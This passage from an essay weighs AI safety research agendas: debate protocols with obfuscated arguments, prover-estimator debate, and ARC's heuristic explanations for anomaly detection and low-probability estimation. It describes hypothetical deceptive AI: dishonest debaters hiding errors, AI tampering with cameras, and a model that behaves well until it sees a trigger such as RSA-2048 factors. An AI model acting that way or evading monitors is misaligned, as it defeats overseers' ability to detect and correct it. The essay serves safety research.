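The rule that survives for a live programme is mostly about keeping records. Before each repair, the team writes down what else it expects the repair to achieve beyond fixing the latest failure, and when it expects to know. When the grant comes up for renewal, the funder checks how many of these predictions came true and how rival approaches did over the same period. If, for example, three repairs in a row have achieved nothing further and a rival is doing better, the funder moves most of the money elsewhere. The limit of three is arbitrary, an objection Feyerabend would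 no doubt have raised, but a team that agrees to it beforehand can't quietly raise it later.

A small group may still have good reason to continue. *After Kuhn*, a set of lecture slides, describes the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means working on it without necessarily believing it. So a funder can think an approach will probably fail and still pay two people to pursue it. The slides leave open how researchers should divide themselves between promising and unpromising lines of work, and nobody seems to have a general answer.

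### When only a branch has failed

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem nearly failed at the final step. *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures* (Rubin and Silverberg, 1994) describes how Wiles announced on 23 June 1993, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge, that he could prove the theorem. By September, mathematicians checking the argument had found a serious gap. Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and he had tried to obtain it by constructing an Euler system, but the construction did not work.

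Andrew Wiles spent months trying to repair his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 1994, he returned to a method he had earlier set aside in favour of the Euler system. This time it worked, with one crucial step proved in a second, shorter paper he wrote with Richard Taylor.

Wiles's goal was to prove Fermat's theorem, and his approach was to go through elliptic curves and modular forms. One required step was the upper limit, and the Euler system and the older method were two branches of the roadmap that led to it. The repeated failures in early 1994 were good evidence against the Euler system, but they gave little reason to doubt the link between elliptic curves and modular forms. That approach remained productive. Darmon (2007) reports in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced* that, six years after the Cambridge lectures, four other mathematicians announced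 a proof that covered all elliptic curves over the rational numbers.

How far a failure spreads depends on its cause. A problem specific to one branch leaves the others unaffected, but if several branches rely on the same false assumption, they all fail. In the monitoring example, a team could try a dozen kinds of classifier and count them as a dozen branches. If code contains no evidence of intent, all twelve fail because they read only code. The approach then can't reach the goal, though a different approach might.

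The same caution applies to the six ideas that Buhl and colleagues list for exploration guarantees. If several of them turned out to rely on further training to bring out a strategy that a debater is hiding, evidence that training can't do this would count against all of those ideas at once.

Research teams can take too much comfort from Wiles's example. He turned to a specific method he had already worked on, whereas a team that expects to "find another way" may have no such method. His story is also famous because it ended well, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries succeed.

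### Whether to attempt the hardest step first

If a roadmap has one step that will probably fail, starting with it can save time. Suppose a team has two required steps that it can do in either order, each taking two years. The easy one has a 90 percent chance of success and the hard one 30 percent, and the team stops as soon as either fails. Starting with the easy step takes 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 years on average, while starting with the hard one takes 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 years. Doing the hard step first therefore saves an average of 1.2 years, and the chance of completing both is 27 percent in either order.

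Teams often work on the easy steps first, because these produce regular results and are more fun. A team can make visible progress for years on the parts of an agenda it knows how to do without starting on the part that will decide the outcome.

When steps can go in any order, the team should start with the one that has the highest chance of failure per year of work, which isn't always the hardest. Suppose the hard step takes ten years, with the same 30 percent chance of success, and the easy one takes six months, with an 80 percent chance. If the team stops when a step fails, starting with the easy step takes 8.5 years on average, compared with 10.15 for starting with the hard one.

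The larger problem is that research steps often have to be done in a particular order. Newton started with one planet and a fixed sun because he could solve that case, and he used each solution to reach the next problem. Before Frey and Ribet, a mathematician who wanted to begin with the hardest part of Fermat's Last Theorem would not have known that this part concerned modular forms. A team that attempts such a step too early may fail for lack of tools and mistake the failure for evidence of a dead end. Easier work is worth doing first if it supplies those tools or helps the team judge whether the hard step is possible.

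A team can sometimes test the hardest step quickly, without trying to complete it. Before it spent two years collecting examples, the monitoring team could have asked engineers to plant fifty flaws in working code, mixed them with fifty honest mistakes, and checked whether experienced reviewers could tell them apart. If the reviewers did no better than chance, the team would have learned in a few weeks that it needed a way to tell malice from carelessness. The step might still be possible, since a classifier might detect signs that people miss.

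## AI safety via debate: the problem of obfuscated arguments

Researchers working on AI debate ran a cheap early test of this kind, using people in place of the AI systems. The test exposed a problem they have only partly solved.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose answers are too hard for people to check directly. The debaters keep narrowing their dispute until it concerns something small, so the judge does not need to understand the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value, the code's author traces through the function, and the reviewer objects to one step, which calls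 an outside library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs, and the judge can look that up.

Debate could save the judge a lot of checking. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one of them is wrong. If the honest debater can say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on, the debate reaches the faulty step in about 20 rounds, and the judge checks only that step. Each extra round doubles the length of argument the judge can handle.

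### The original hope

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving or checking them grows with their size. Roughly, work is feasible if it grows polynomially, for example with the square of the size, and infeasible if it grows exponentially, for example by doubling with each added item. Three classes matter for debate:

- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, even if it needs an exponentially long time. A typical example is working out which player can force a win in certain board games, on larger and larger boards.
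- **NEXP** contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long.
- **MA** contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof short enough for a checker to read in full. The checker may use random numbers and accepts a small chance of error. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it.

Most complexity theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

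In their 2020 report *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano recall that the original paper showed how a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate. They had since extended this to NEXP by letting the debaters cross-examine each other. A human could then supervise any answer backed by an argument with understandable steps, however long the argument was.

Both results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. The researchers did not expect real AI systems to have this, but hoped the systems would learn shortcuts good enough to guide them through arguments too long to write out.

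### What happened when people debated

Barnes and Christiano tried debate on physics questions, with human debaters and human judges. They chose judges who passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the questions would be hard for them.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the researchers introduced a fixed format of claims and objections. Others made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. If the debater was an AI, the new rules let the opponent question a copy saved when it made the statement, without access to the rest of the debate. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead. Some debaters kept the debate from ending by repeating the same question, so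 the researchers made debaters give up a little of their score to choose where the debate went next.

One problem remained after all these changes. A dishonest debater can often make a large argument containing a fatal error that neither side knows how to locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. In the example with a million steps, an honest debater who had to guess in each of 20 rounds which half of the remaining steps contained the error would find it in about one in a million debates.

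The judge can't reject every long argument of this sort, because some honest arguments are also long and need many steps to be correct for the conclusion to follow. Every step that the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one, so a judge who checks only a few steps will rarely see the difference.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". If the debaters can do only a feasible amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, so the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument. This leaves a much smaller role for debate. They point out that, with enough computing power to check every step, both debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check them.

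Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when the best play was too hard to compute. The experiments showed that people could often exploit this weakness in ordinary language, which made it much harder to dismiss as a theoretical curiosity. Barnes and Christiano also expected the same limit to affect iterated amplification, a related method in which a model answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones, so switching to that method would not avoid the problem.

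### Prover-estimator debate

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by no longer narrowing the dispute step by step. In their method, doubly-efficient debate, one AI system writes out its entire reasoning, the other points to a faulty step, and the human judges that step. The honest side needs little more computation than solving the task itself would take. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of the reasoning a human can follow may be far longer than the one the AI system uses, perhaps too long to write out. If the debaters go back to narrowing the dispute round by round to save work, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

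The following year, the same three researchers introduced prover-estimator debate, which keeps the narrowing but changes what the honest side has to do. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe it with two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
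4. The debate continues with that subclaim, until the claims are simple enough for a human to judge.

Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses the points she gains. If Alice hides one false subclaim among 100 and doesn't know which it is, Bob can give each a 1 percent chance of being false. Alice can't gain points from these estimates unless she can find the false subclaim. Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw himself, which the older method required.

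Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average winnings low and needs little more computation than she uses. If Alice is honest, she can win no matter what Bob does, as long as she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable.

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the main claim. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and however the errors are correlated, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. A low *ρ* means the argument is robust.

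For example, suppose a claim about a drug is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. Seventeen of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is about 4. If the claim instead depends on all 99 subclaims being true, as the conclusion of a mathematical proof depends on every step, a single error overturns it and *ρ* is 99.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds without stability. The method tends to reject unstable arguments, so honest debaters can lose when they have no stable way to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. This seems reasonable for a drug trial, though less so for a proof. They suggest debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for the rest.

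The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error and corrected the definition. In practice, the corrected proof covers only claims that Alice breaks into a small number of parts, because the bound on Bob's effort grows roughly eightfold with each additional part. The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no way to find it, because the procedure it uses requires already knowing the right answers.

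### Barnes's objection

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Elizabeth Barnes admired the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods of this kind. Irving agreed and added that his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets to look for the problem, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it.

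Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch with Buhl, was less convinced by Barnes. He suggested that the new guarantee against dishonest arguments should change the minds of most people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 report. She said one could always get safety by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty had been accepting honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones. Irving did not respond to that remark in the thread, so his agreement covers only her more general point.

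Barnes seems right about the original examples. Many of the honest physics arguments were long and needed nearly all their steps to be correct, which made them unstable. She acknowledged that the debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, and Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. Ten studies may look like ten separate reasons to believe something even though they all rely on the same faulty measurement.

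### A limit on what debate can do

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks down her claim, but Bob may now object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he does, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question instead of on average.

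In the drug example, if Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her and the majority actually doesn't, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the debate goes three levels deep with the same proportions at each level, he catches her in at least one debate in 64. About 300 debates would catch her 99 percent of the time, whereas checking everything would mean examining 99³, or almost a million, of the smallest claims. If she needs all 99 subclaims at every level, Bob's chance of catching a single hidden error falls to about one in a million, and debate takes no less work than checking everything.

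Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. With *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a protocol needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ questions to find a flaw reliably, and theirs needs roughly that many. Their measure of sensitivity is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability, so the stability assumption cannot be just a weakness of the 2025 proof.

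The bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box, so Bob and the judge can learn the answers to the smallest questions only by asking them one at a time. A real AI debater might have learned to recognise which part of an argument looks wrong, as an experienced engineer often can. Barnes had hoped for a protocol that could tell when the debaters would find a flaw if there were one, and the bound does not rule that out. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They think it implausible that researchers could open the black box completely, because this would be like reading the code that runs human judgement.

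### What happens in training

In the safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues include a solution to obfuscated arguments, exploration guarantees and good human input among the things debate still needs. Of the sketch's four claims, obfuscation mainly threatens the one about how rarely the debaters give wrong answers. The other three, including the claim that training brings the debaters close to their best strategies, need separate evidence.

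In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training works. They trained a prover on questions about long passages of text using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns. They trained the estimator separately to give accurate probabilities and used stronger language models in place of the human judge.

Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and the prover barely changed from the model it started as. Guan and Hou report that four assumptions of the theory broke down:

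- The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate.
- The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support.
- The prover did not learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes.
- The judge's feedback was noisy and only weakly related to the right answers.

Guan and Hou consider these failures structural rather than a matter of scale, but their experiment can't show that. Most of it used a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the largest model had 8 billion, which is small by current standards. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds. A prover that hardly changes during training is little evidence of where the incentives would lead a more capable one. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results do not refute the method.

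Other forms of debate have done better with stronger models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares debate training with training a single model to please an AI judge on mathematics problems. The single model's scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and debate training reduced this effect. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat having one AI system advise the judge, but only if the judge was capable enough. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, accuracy improved about as much when researchers optimised one debater against a fixed critic as when they optimised both. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from criticism in general rather than from the contest that the theory describes.

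These experiments used tasks such as mathematics and programming, where researchers can check the answers. This makes accuracy easy to measure but leaves Irving's complaint about weak experiments largely unanswered, because a method may do well on such tasks and still fail on arguments so large that nobody can find the mistake.

### Dead end, prerequisite and narrowed goal

How the finding affects debate depends on which goal is the baseline. The 2018 theorem still holds, because it concerns debaters with unlimited computing power. But Barnes and Christiano describe a broader goal of learning anything a model knows, and they had hoped debate could verify any claim that had an argument with understandable steps, even if the argument was impossibly long.

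Debate that narrows a dispute round by round looks like a dead end for that ambition. The human experiments revealed an obstacle that several rule changes did not remove, and the later bound explains why similar changes will probably keep failing. The proof is strong evidence, but it doesn't cover protocols that use what the debaters themselves know.

If the goal is instead to supervise answers that have stable arguments, dealing with obfuscation is a discovered prerequisite, because otherwise a dishonest debater could win even when the honest one had a good argument. Researchers have now largely completed that step in theory. If the baseline is May 2025, however, it doesn't count as discovered, because the safety case sketch already listed it as a gap.

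The second goal is narrower than the first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say plainly that their method will reject some true answers that both debaters know, but a funder who reads only that researchers have "avoided" obfuscated arguments could miss this limitation. Barnes thought the 2025 paper's title a bit misleading for this reason and expected its authors to change it, but the July 2026 version keeps it.

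Whether a newer concern counts as an addition or a prerequisite again depends on the baseline. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can reach the right verdict while the debaters choose what else the judge learns from it. Controlling this is an addition if the goal is only correct verdicts. It is probably a prerequisite for Buhl and colleagues, who want a research assistant that won't sabotage the work, because a system that could use true statements to steer its users might sabotage the work that way.

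A protocol that handles unstable arguments by using the debaters' own knowledge would reopen debate as an approach to the 2018 goal. A proof that no such protocol can beat the bound would rule it out.

For the narrowed goal, researchers need to know how many important questions have stable arguments that AI systems can find. Barnes and Christiano believed in 2020 that many important decisions lack such arguments, but nobody seems to have counted how many. A team could take questions from AI safety research whose answers are now well established, have honest debaters defend the right answers as robustly as they can, and record how often expert judges reach the right verdict. Barnes recommends asking whether judges are right with very high reliability, rather than whether debate beats another method by a statistically significant margin. Pfau suggests a harder test, in which debaters who can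 see a textbook's proof argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who cannot see the proof. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence in that test. If honest debaters usually win such tests, narrowing the goal loses little of practical value. If they usually lose, debate may be safe to use but will reject too many true answers to supervise much of the research it was meant for.

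## The Alignment Research Center's search for explanations of neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate what an AI system will do from the numbers inside it, rather than have people judge the system by its arguments, as in debate. Christiano, who co-wrote the 2020 report on debate, founded ARC as a nonprofit and describes its subject as "white-box analysis of neural networks". ARC has changed its roadmap a good deal since 2021. A former ARC researcher has explained in detail why he expects the agenda to fail, and ARC has since answered some of his objections.

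### How the roadmap grew

ARC began with a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which it set out in 2021. The goal is to get an AI system to report what it knows, including things that people cannot check. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. Someone could steal the diamond and make the cameras show it still in place. The AI might know this, but if people reward it whenever the picture looks right, it has no reason to report the theft.

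The picture can look right because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the cameras. To tell these cases apart from inside the AI, ARC needed a precise account of what it means for an output to have a reason. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out an early plan with three steps:

1. Define an explanation formally.
2. Find sufficiently specific explanations for the important things a model does.
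3. Check whether a particular output happened because of a particular explanation.

ARC expected significant progress on defining and checking explanations within six months. It thought the main technical risk lay in finding them.

The explanations are heuristic, meaning they give good reasons for a result without proving it. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes two apart such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If numbers two apart were prime independently of each other, about 1 such pair in 190 would be twin primes, but the actual figure is closer to 1 in 145. Correcting for the fact that numbers two apart are both odd or both even, and for similar effects of 3, 5 and other small divisors, gives about the right figure. This argument convinces most mathematicians that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

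A heuristic explanation of a neural network would start from simple assumptions about the numbers passing through it, then add whatever structure in the network makes those assumptions wrong. The explanation might be as large and unreadable as the network, but that would not matter to ARC because an algorithm, rather than a person, would use it.

This plan depends on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that every surprising mathematical pattern has an explanation not much longer than a description of the pattern. ARC has also stated a version for computations. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes testing that version on certain neural networks whose outputs are nearly independent. If such a network did something that would be extremely unlikely given this near-independence, there should be a short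 explanation.

By 2025, ARC had two uses in mind for its explanations. **Mechanistic anomaly detection** grew out of the checking step in the early plan. Researchers would take a large set of cases without tampering and explain why the cameras show the diamond in them. Once the AI was at work, a program would raise an alarm whenever the cameras showed the diamond for some other reason.

**Low probability estimation** is meant to catch an AI that behaves well during testing and waits for a rare opportunity to do harm. If a system causes a disaster once in 100,000 runs, a developer who tests it 10,000 times will probably see nothing wrong, and can't distinguish it from a system that causes one once in a trillion runs. An algorithm that used an explanation of the network might estimate the rate without waiting for a disaster. The early plan mentioned deceptive systems only as a problem it might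 "also" solve, so this use was not strictly a prerequisite of ELK, but it gave ARC a more concrete way to judge whether an explanation was good enough.

### What an explanation could save

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible saving with a catastrophe detector, a program that checks whether an AI's output would be disastrous. The detector raises the alarm only when three conditions hold. The conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, so the probability of an alarm is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸.

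A tester who fed the AI random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see an alarm, which would take more than 30 years at a billion runs a second. If the tester knew about the three conditions, they could instead estimate how often each one occurs from about a million runs and multiply the three estimates, using 3 million runs in total.

That would give only a rough answer, since a million runs produce one hit per condition on average. Measuring each condition to within about 10 percent would take roughly 100 million runs, or 300 million for all three. 10¹⁸ runs is still more than 3 billion times as many.

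The shortcut of multiplying the probabilities works only if the conditions are independent. If the same inputs trigger all three, the true probability is one in a million, and multiplying gives an answer a trillion times too low. So most of the difficulty is in finding out how the conditions are related, which may depend on the AI, the detector and the inputs.

### Why Matolcsi became sceptical

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025. His three 2025 posts, collected as *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, describe the problems that led him to leave. He gave the full plan roughly a 0 percent chance of success, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. He did think the work might produce a useful technique by accident, as other interpretability research had produced sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a network.

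His first difficulty was that nobody has created a formal language for heuristic arguments, although mathematicians have long had them for proofs. ARC had deprioritized its own attempt. He also doubted the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture, for example, concerns square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect such grids to exist for every size divisible by four, but ARC could not find a simple reason why they should.

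Everything else on the roadmap depended on this step. A reader of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an earlier overview by ARC's Jacob Hilton, liked the idea of heuristic explanations but had seen no results that justified putting them at the root of the diagram.

Matolcsi worried most about what he called empirical regularities, facts that a network learns from the world. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote those words together, for reasons that lie in American politics and not in the network. Researchers explaining the network have to take such facts as given. But if they also take "the model behaves well when asked" as a fact about the world, their explanation is useless for detecting deception.

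In 2025, ARC planned to score explanations by how much they explained and how important that was, then search for a good one using a limited amount of computation. Matolcsi did not see how to decide where the search should look. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached anything to do with deception.

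In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi returned to the diamond example. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots that the AI has never seen, and the AI defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi expected such cases to cause false alarms, even when the thief only used an unfamiliar drill.

ARC proposed detecting camera tampering by checking whether the cameras would still agree if half of the AI's actions were undone. If the AI had tampered with them, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Undoing half of an honest AI's actions might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi thought this clever but pointed out that a thief may tamper with the cameras too. An honest AI that protects every camera would then appear to have tampered with them, because undoing half of its work would leave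 some cameras under the thief's control. ARC acknowledged the problem and had no solution.

An AI that turns on people when it sees an opportunity may also be acting for its usual reason. If it behaved well throughout training in order to gain power later, its good behaviour and its betrayal have the same explanation.

His first objection in *Low Probability Estimation* concerns independence. If an AI misbehaves only when a message is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, the chance of misbehavior depends on how often these qualities occur together in real messages, which nobody can determine from the network alone. He also repeated Christiano's example of an AI that decides to behave until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them. The probability that a set of test inputs drawn up beforehand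 would contain the right factors is vanishingly small, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be close to zero.

Early results were also weak. ARC's methods did worse than importance sampling, an existing technique that oversamples inputs that are likely to cause problems and then corrects for the oversampling. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same research, ARC's methods still beat ordinary random sampling.

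ARC often replied that an estimate need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi never understood what this meant in general. In the clearest case, a scheming model has an estimate of when its trigger will appear, and ARC would have to extract that estimate. But extracting information that a model conceals is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem the explanations were supposed to solve.

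This circularity is his best evidence of a dead end, but it applies to only one interpretation of one use. Elsewhere he mostly argued that ARC was attempting something enormous and had almost no idea what the finished algorithms would look like. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York. That is a good reason to give the agenda low odds, but it isn't evidence that the approach cannot work, and an estimate of about 0 percent seems too low.

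### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted a more definite standard, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, researchers should be able to estimate any property of a network by reasoning from its structure at least as well as they could by running it on random inputs.

A tester who averages a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gets an expected squared error of ε² × *V*, where *V* is the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, the tester runs the network 10,000 times. If the network answers "yes" half the time, *V* is 0.25 and the typical error is half a percentage point. ARC wants an estimator that is at least as accurate in about the same computing time, using an explanation roughly no longer than the network's list of parameters.

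An explanation could satisfy this version of the principle simply by containing the answer, so ARC requires a single explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. In a more practical version, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training itself, which would roughly double the total computation.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC uses without a formal definition. Roughly, it must never assume that the network behaves the same way on inputs it hasn't examined as on those it has. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries, sampling gives an estimate of about 1 for the average output. A mechanistic estimator that has only a rough argument for an average of 0 takes those 100 outputs into account, but keeps its estimate of 0 for the remaining inputs until it has an explanation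 that supports a different one. This restriction matters because a deceptive AI may be behaving well only on the inputs that people are likely to try.

An explanation can save work without containing the answer. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits of input and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, while a simple argument gives an estimate of 50 percent. Detecting the difference by random sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits gives the exact figure.

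In Lakatos's terms, the new standard was theoretically progressive, because ARC could now be shown wrong in specific ways. Some successes followed. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple network made of successive layers, when its weights are random. The method starts with the known statistics of the inputs, such as their means and correlations, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn, without running the network. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

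Random networks are untrained, so they have no learned structure to explain, and the estimator works with an empty explanation. The result is therefore good evidence that structural estimates can compete with sampling, but little evidence that ARC can find explanations, which is the problem that worried ARC from the beginning. The same limitation applies to the public contest in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks.

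ARC has made some progress on a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer. By late 2025 it had worked out what the explanation should contain and believed that a program could collect that information during training. Using the explanation meant summing an infinite series, which ARC could do by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. It was still looking for an efficient method for smaller hidden layers.

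### What ARC's 2026 answers settle

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. Around then, someone who had just returned to ARC, almost certainly Christiano, replied to Matolcsi's first post that most of its questions now had much clearer answers.

The reply deals best with the problem of where to spend effort. ARC now wants a single explanation of all the structure that a model acquires in training, instead of a ranking of the things worth explaining. The estimator can work out unimportant details when someone asks. ARC also no longer treats facts that follow from computation alone as brute facts. For example, it should be able to work out how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen, instead of accepting the queen's value as given.

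This removes an awkward choice but makes the task larger, as the reply concedes. ARC now has to explain everything a model has learned, whereas its random networks had learned nothing. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the new plan, so his lack of objection shouldn't count as agreement.

Facts about the world are still a problem, though ARC now has an outline of how to handle them. It would learn facts about the data by ordinary sampling, then explain mechanically how the network behaves given those facts. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, defends this division in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself rather than for ARC. He argues that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nobody has shaped the world that way unless someone has poisoned the data.

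The reply adds that ARC would prefer the simplest facts that explain the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The distinction is sensible and might keep deception from being accepted as a brute fact, but ARC has not tested it. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data.

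Finding explanations is also an unsolved problem. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into useful advice, and calls continued failure on simple cases "a huge red flag". He thinks the search has to happen during training, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can recover its workings from the finished code. If training can hide a network's structure in a similar way, ARC has to record the structure as it forms.

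If a company was building on a model it had trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask it to start again, which could be awkward. Matolcsi had already asked what ARC would do in that case.

### The 2025 and 2026 roadmaps compared

In Winer's version of the plan, ARC would monitor training, turn the structure it finds into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe on realistic inputs, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The table compares this with the roadmap Matolcsi described.

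| Part of the roadmap | 2025 | 2026 | Reading of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of explanation | A formal language for heuristic arguments | Advice for estimators that must match sampling | New branch of the same step |
| Search for explanations | During training, ranked by importance | During training, covering all learned structure | Ranking dropped with the old branch |
| Real-world data | An obstacle that ARC mostly put off | A separate step | Discovered prerequisite |
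| Low probability estimation | One of two main uses | The main use | Branch kept |
| Anomaly detection | One of two main uses | Optional | Branch dropped, at some cost to the 2021 goal |
| Standard of good behaviour | Often assumed, in the form of a reliable catastrophe detector | A separate step | Partly an old assumption, partly a larger goal |

Dealing with real-world data is the clearest discovered prerequisite. ARC had hoped to postpone it for a while by studying networks that perform purely mathematical tasks. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, an ARC researcher first defended this plan and then, after talking to colleagues, agreed that no realistic use for alignment could avoid real-world data. The original goal concerned AI systems that learn from the world, so it had always required dealing with such data. However, the need to separate what the data contributes from what the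 network does comes from ARC's approach.

Anomaly detection is harder to classify. In 2025, ARC wanted explanations good enough for anomaly detection or low probability estimation, and preferably both. Either was enough, so ARC could drop one without changing its goal. It had good reason to drop anomaly detection, since Winer cannot describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

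The loss is more serious when measured against the 2021 baseline. An estimate of how often a detector will raise the alarm is only as useful as the detector, and an AI that can fool the cameras may be able to fool the detector too. Anomaly detection was supposed to catch this. ARC still hopes to distinguish a good outcome from one that merely looks good, but without anomaly detection it needs another way. Until it has one, the active part of the roadmap serves a narrower goal than ELK. Winer openly marks the step as optional.

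Dropping anomaly detection also makes low probability estimation, and therefore the RSA-2048 example, more important. Matolcsi reported that ARC expected to need a more sophisticated method for such triggers and had not proposed one. Neither Winer nor the 2026 reply offers an answer.

In 2025, one ARC researcher suggested aiming instead for a theory of heuristic explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Such a theory would probably be useful for something, and anomaly detection would be only a test case. A funder who accepted this goal would lose little when ARC set anomaly detection aside, though one who had paid for ELK would be getting different research from what they had funded.

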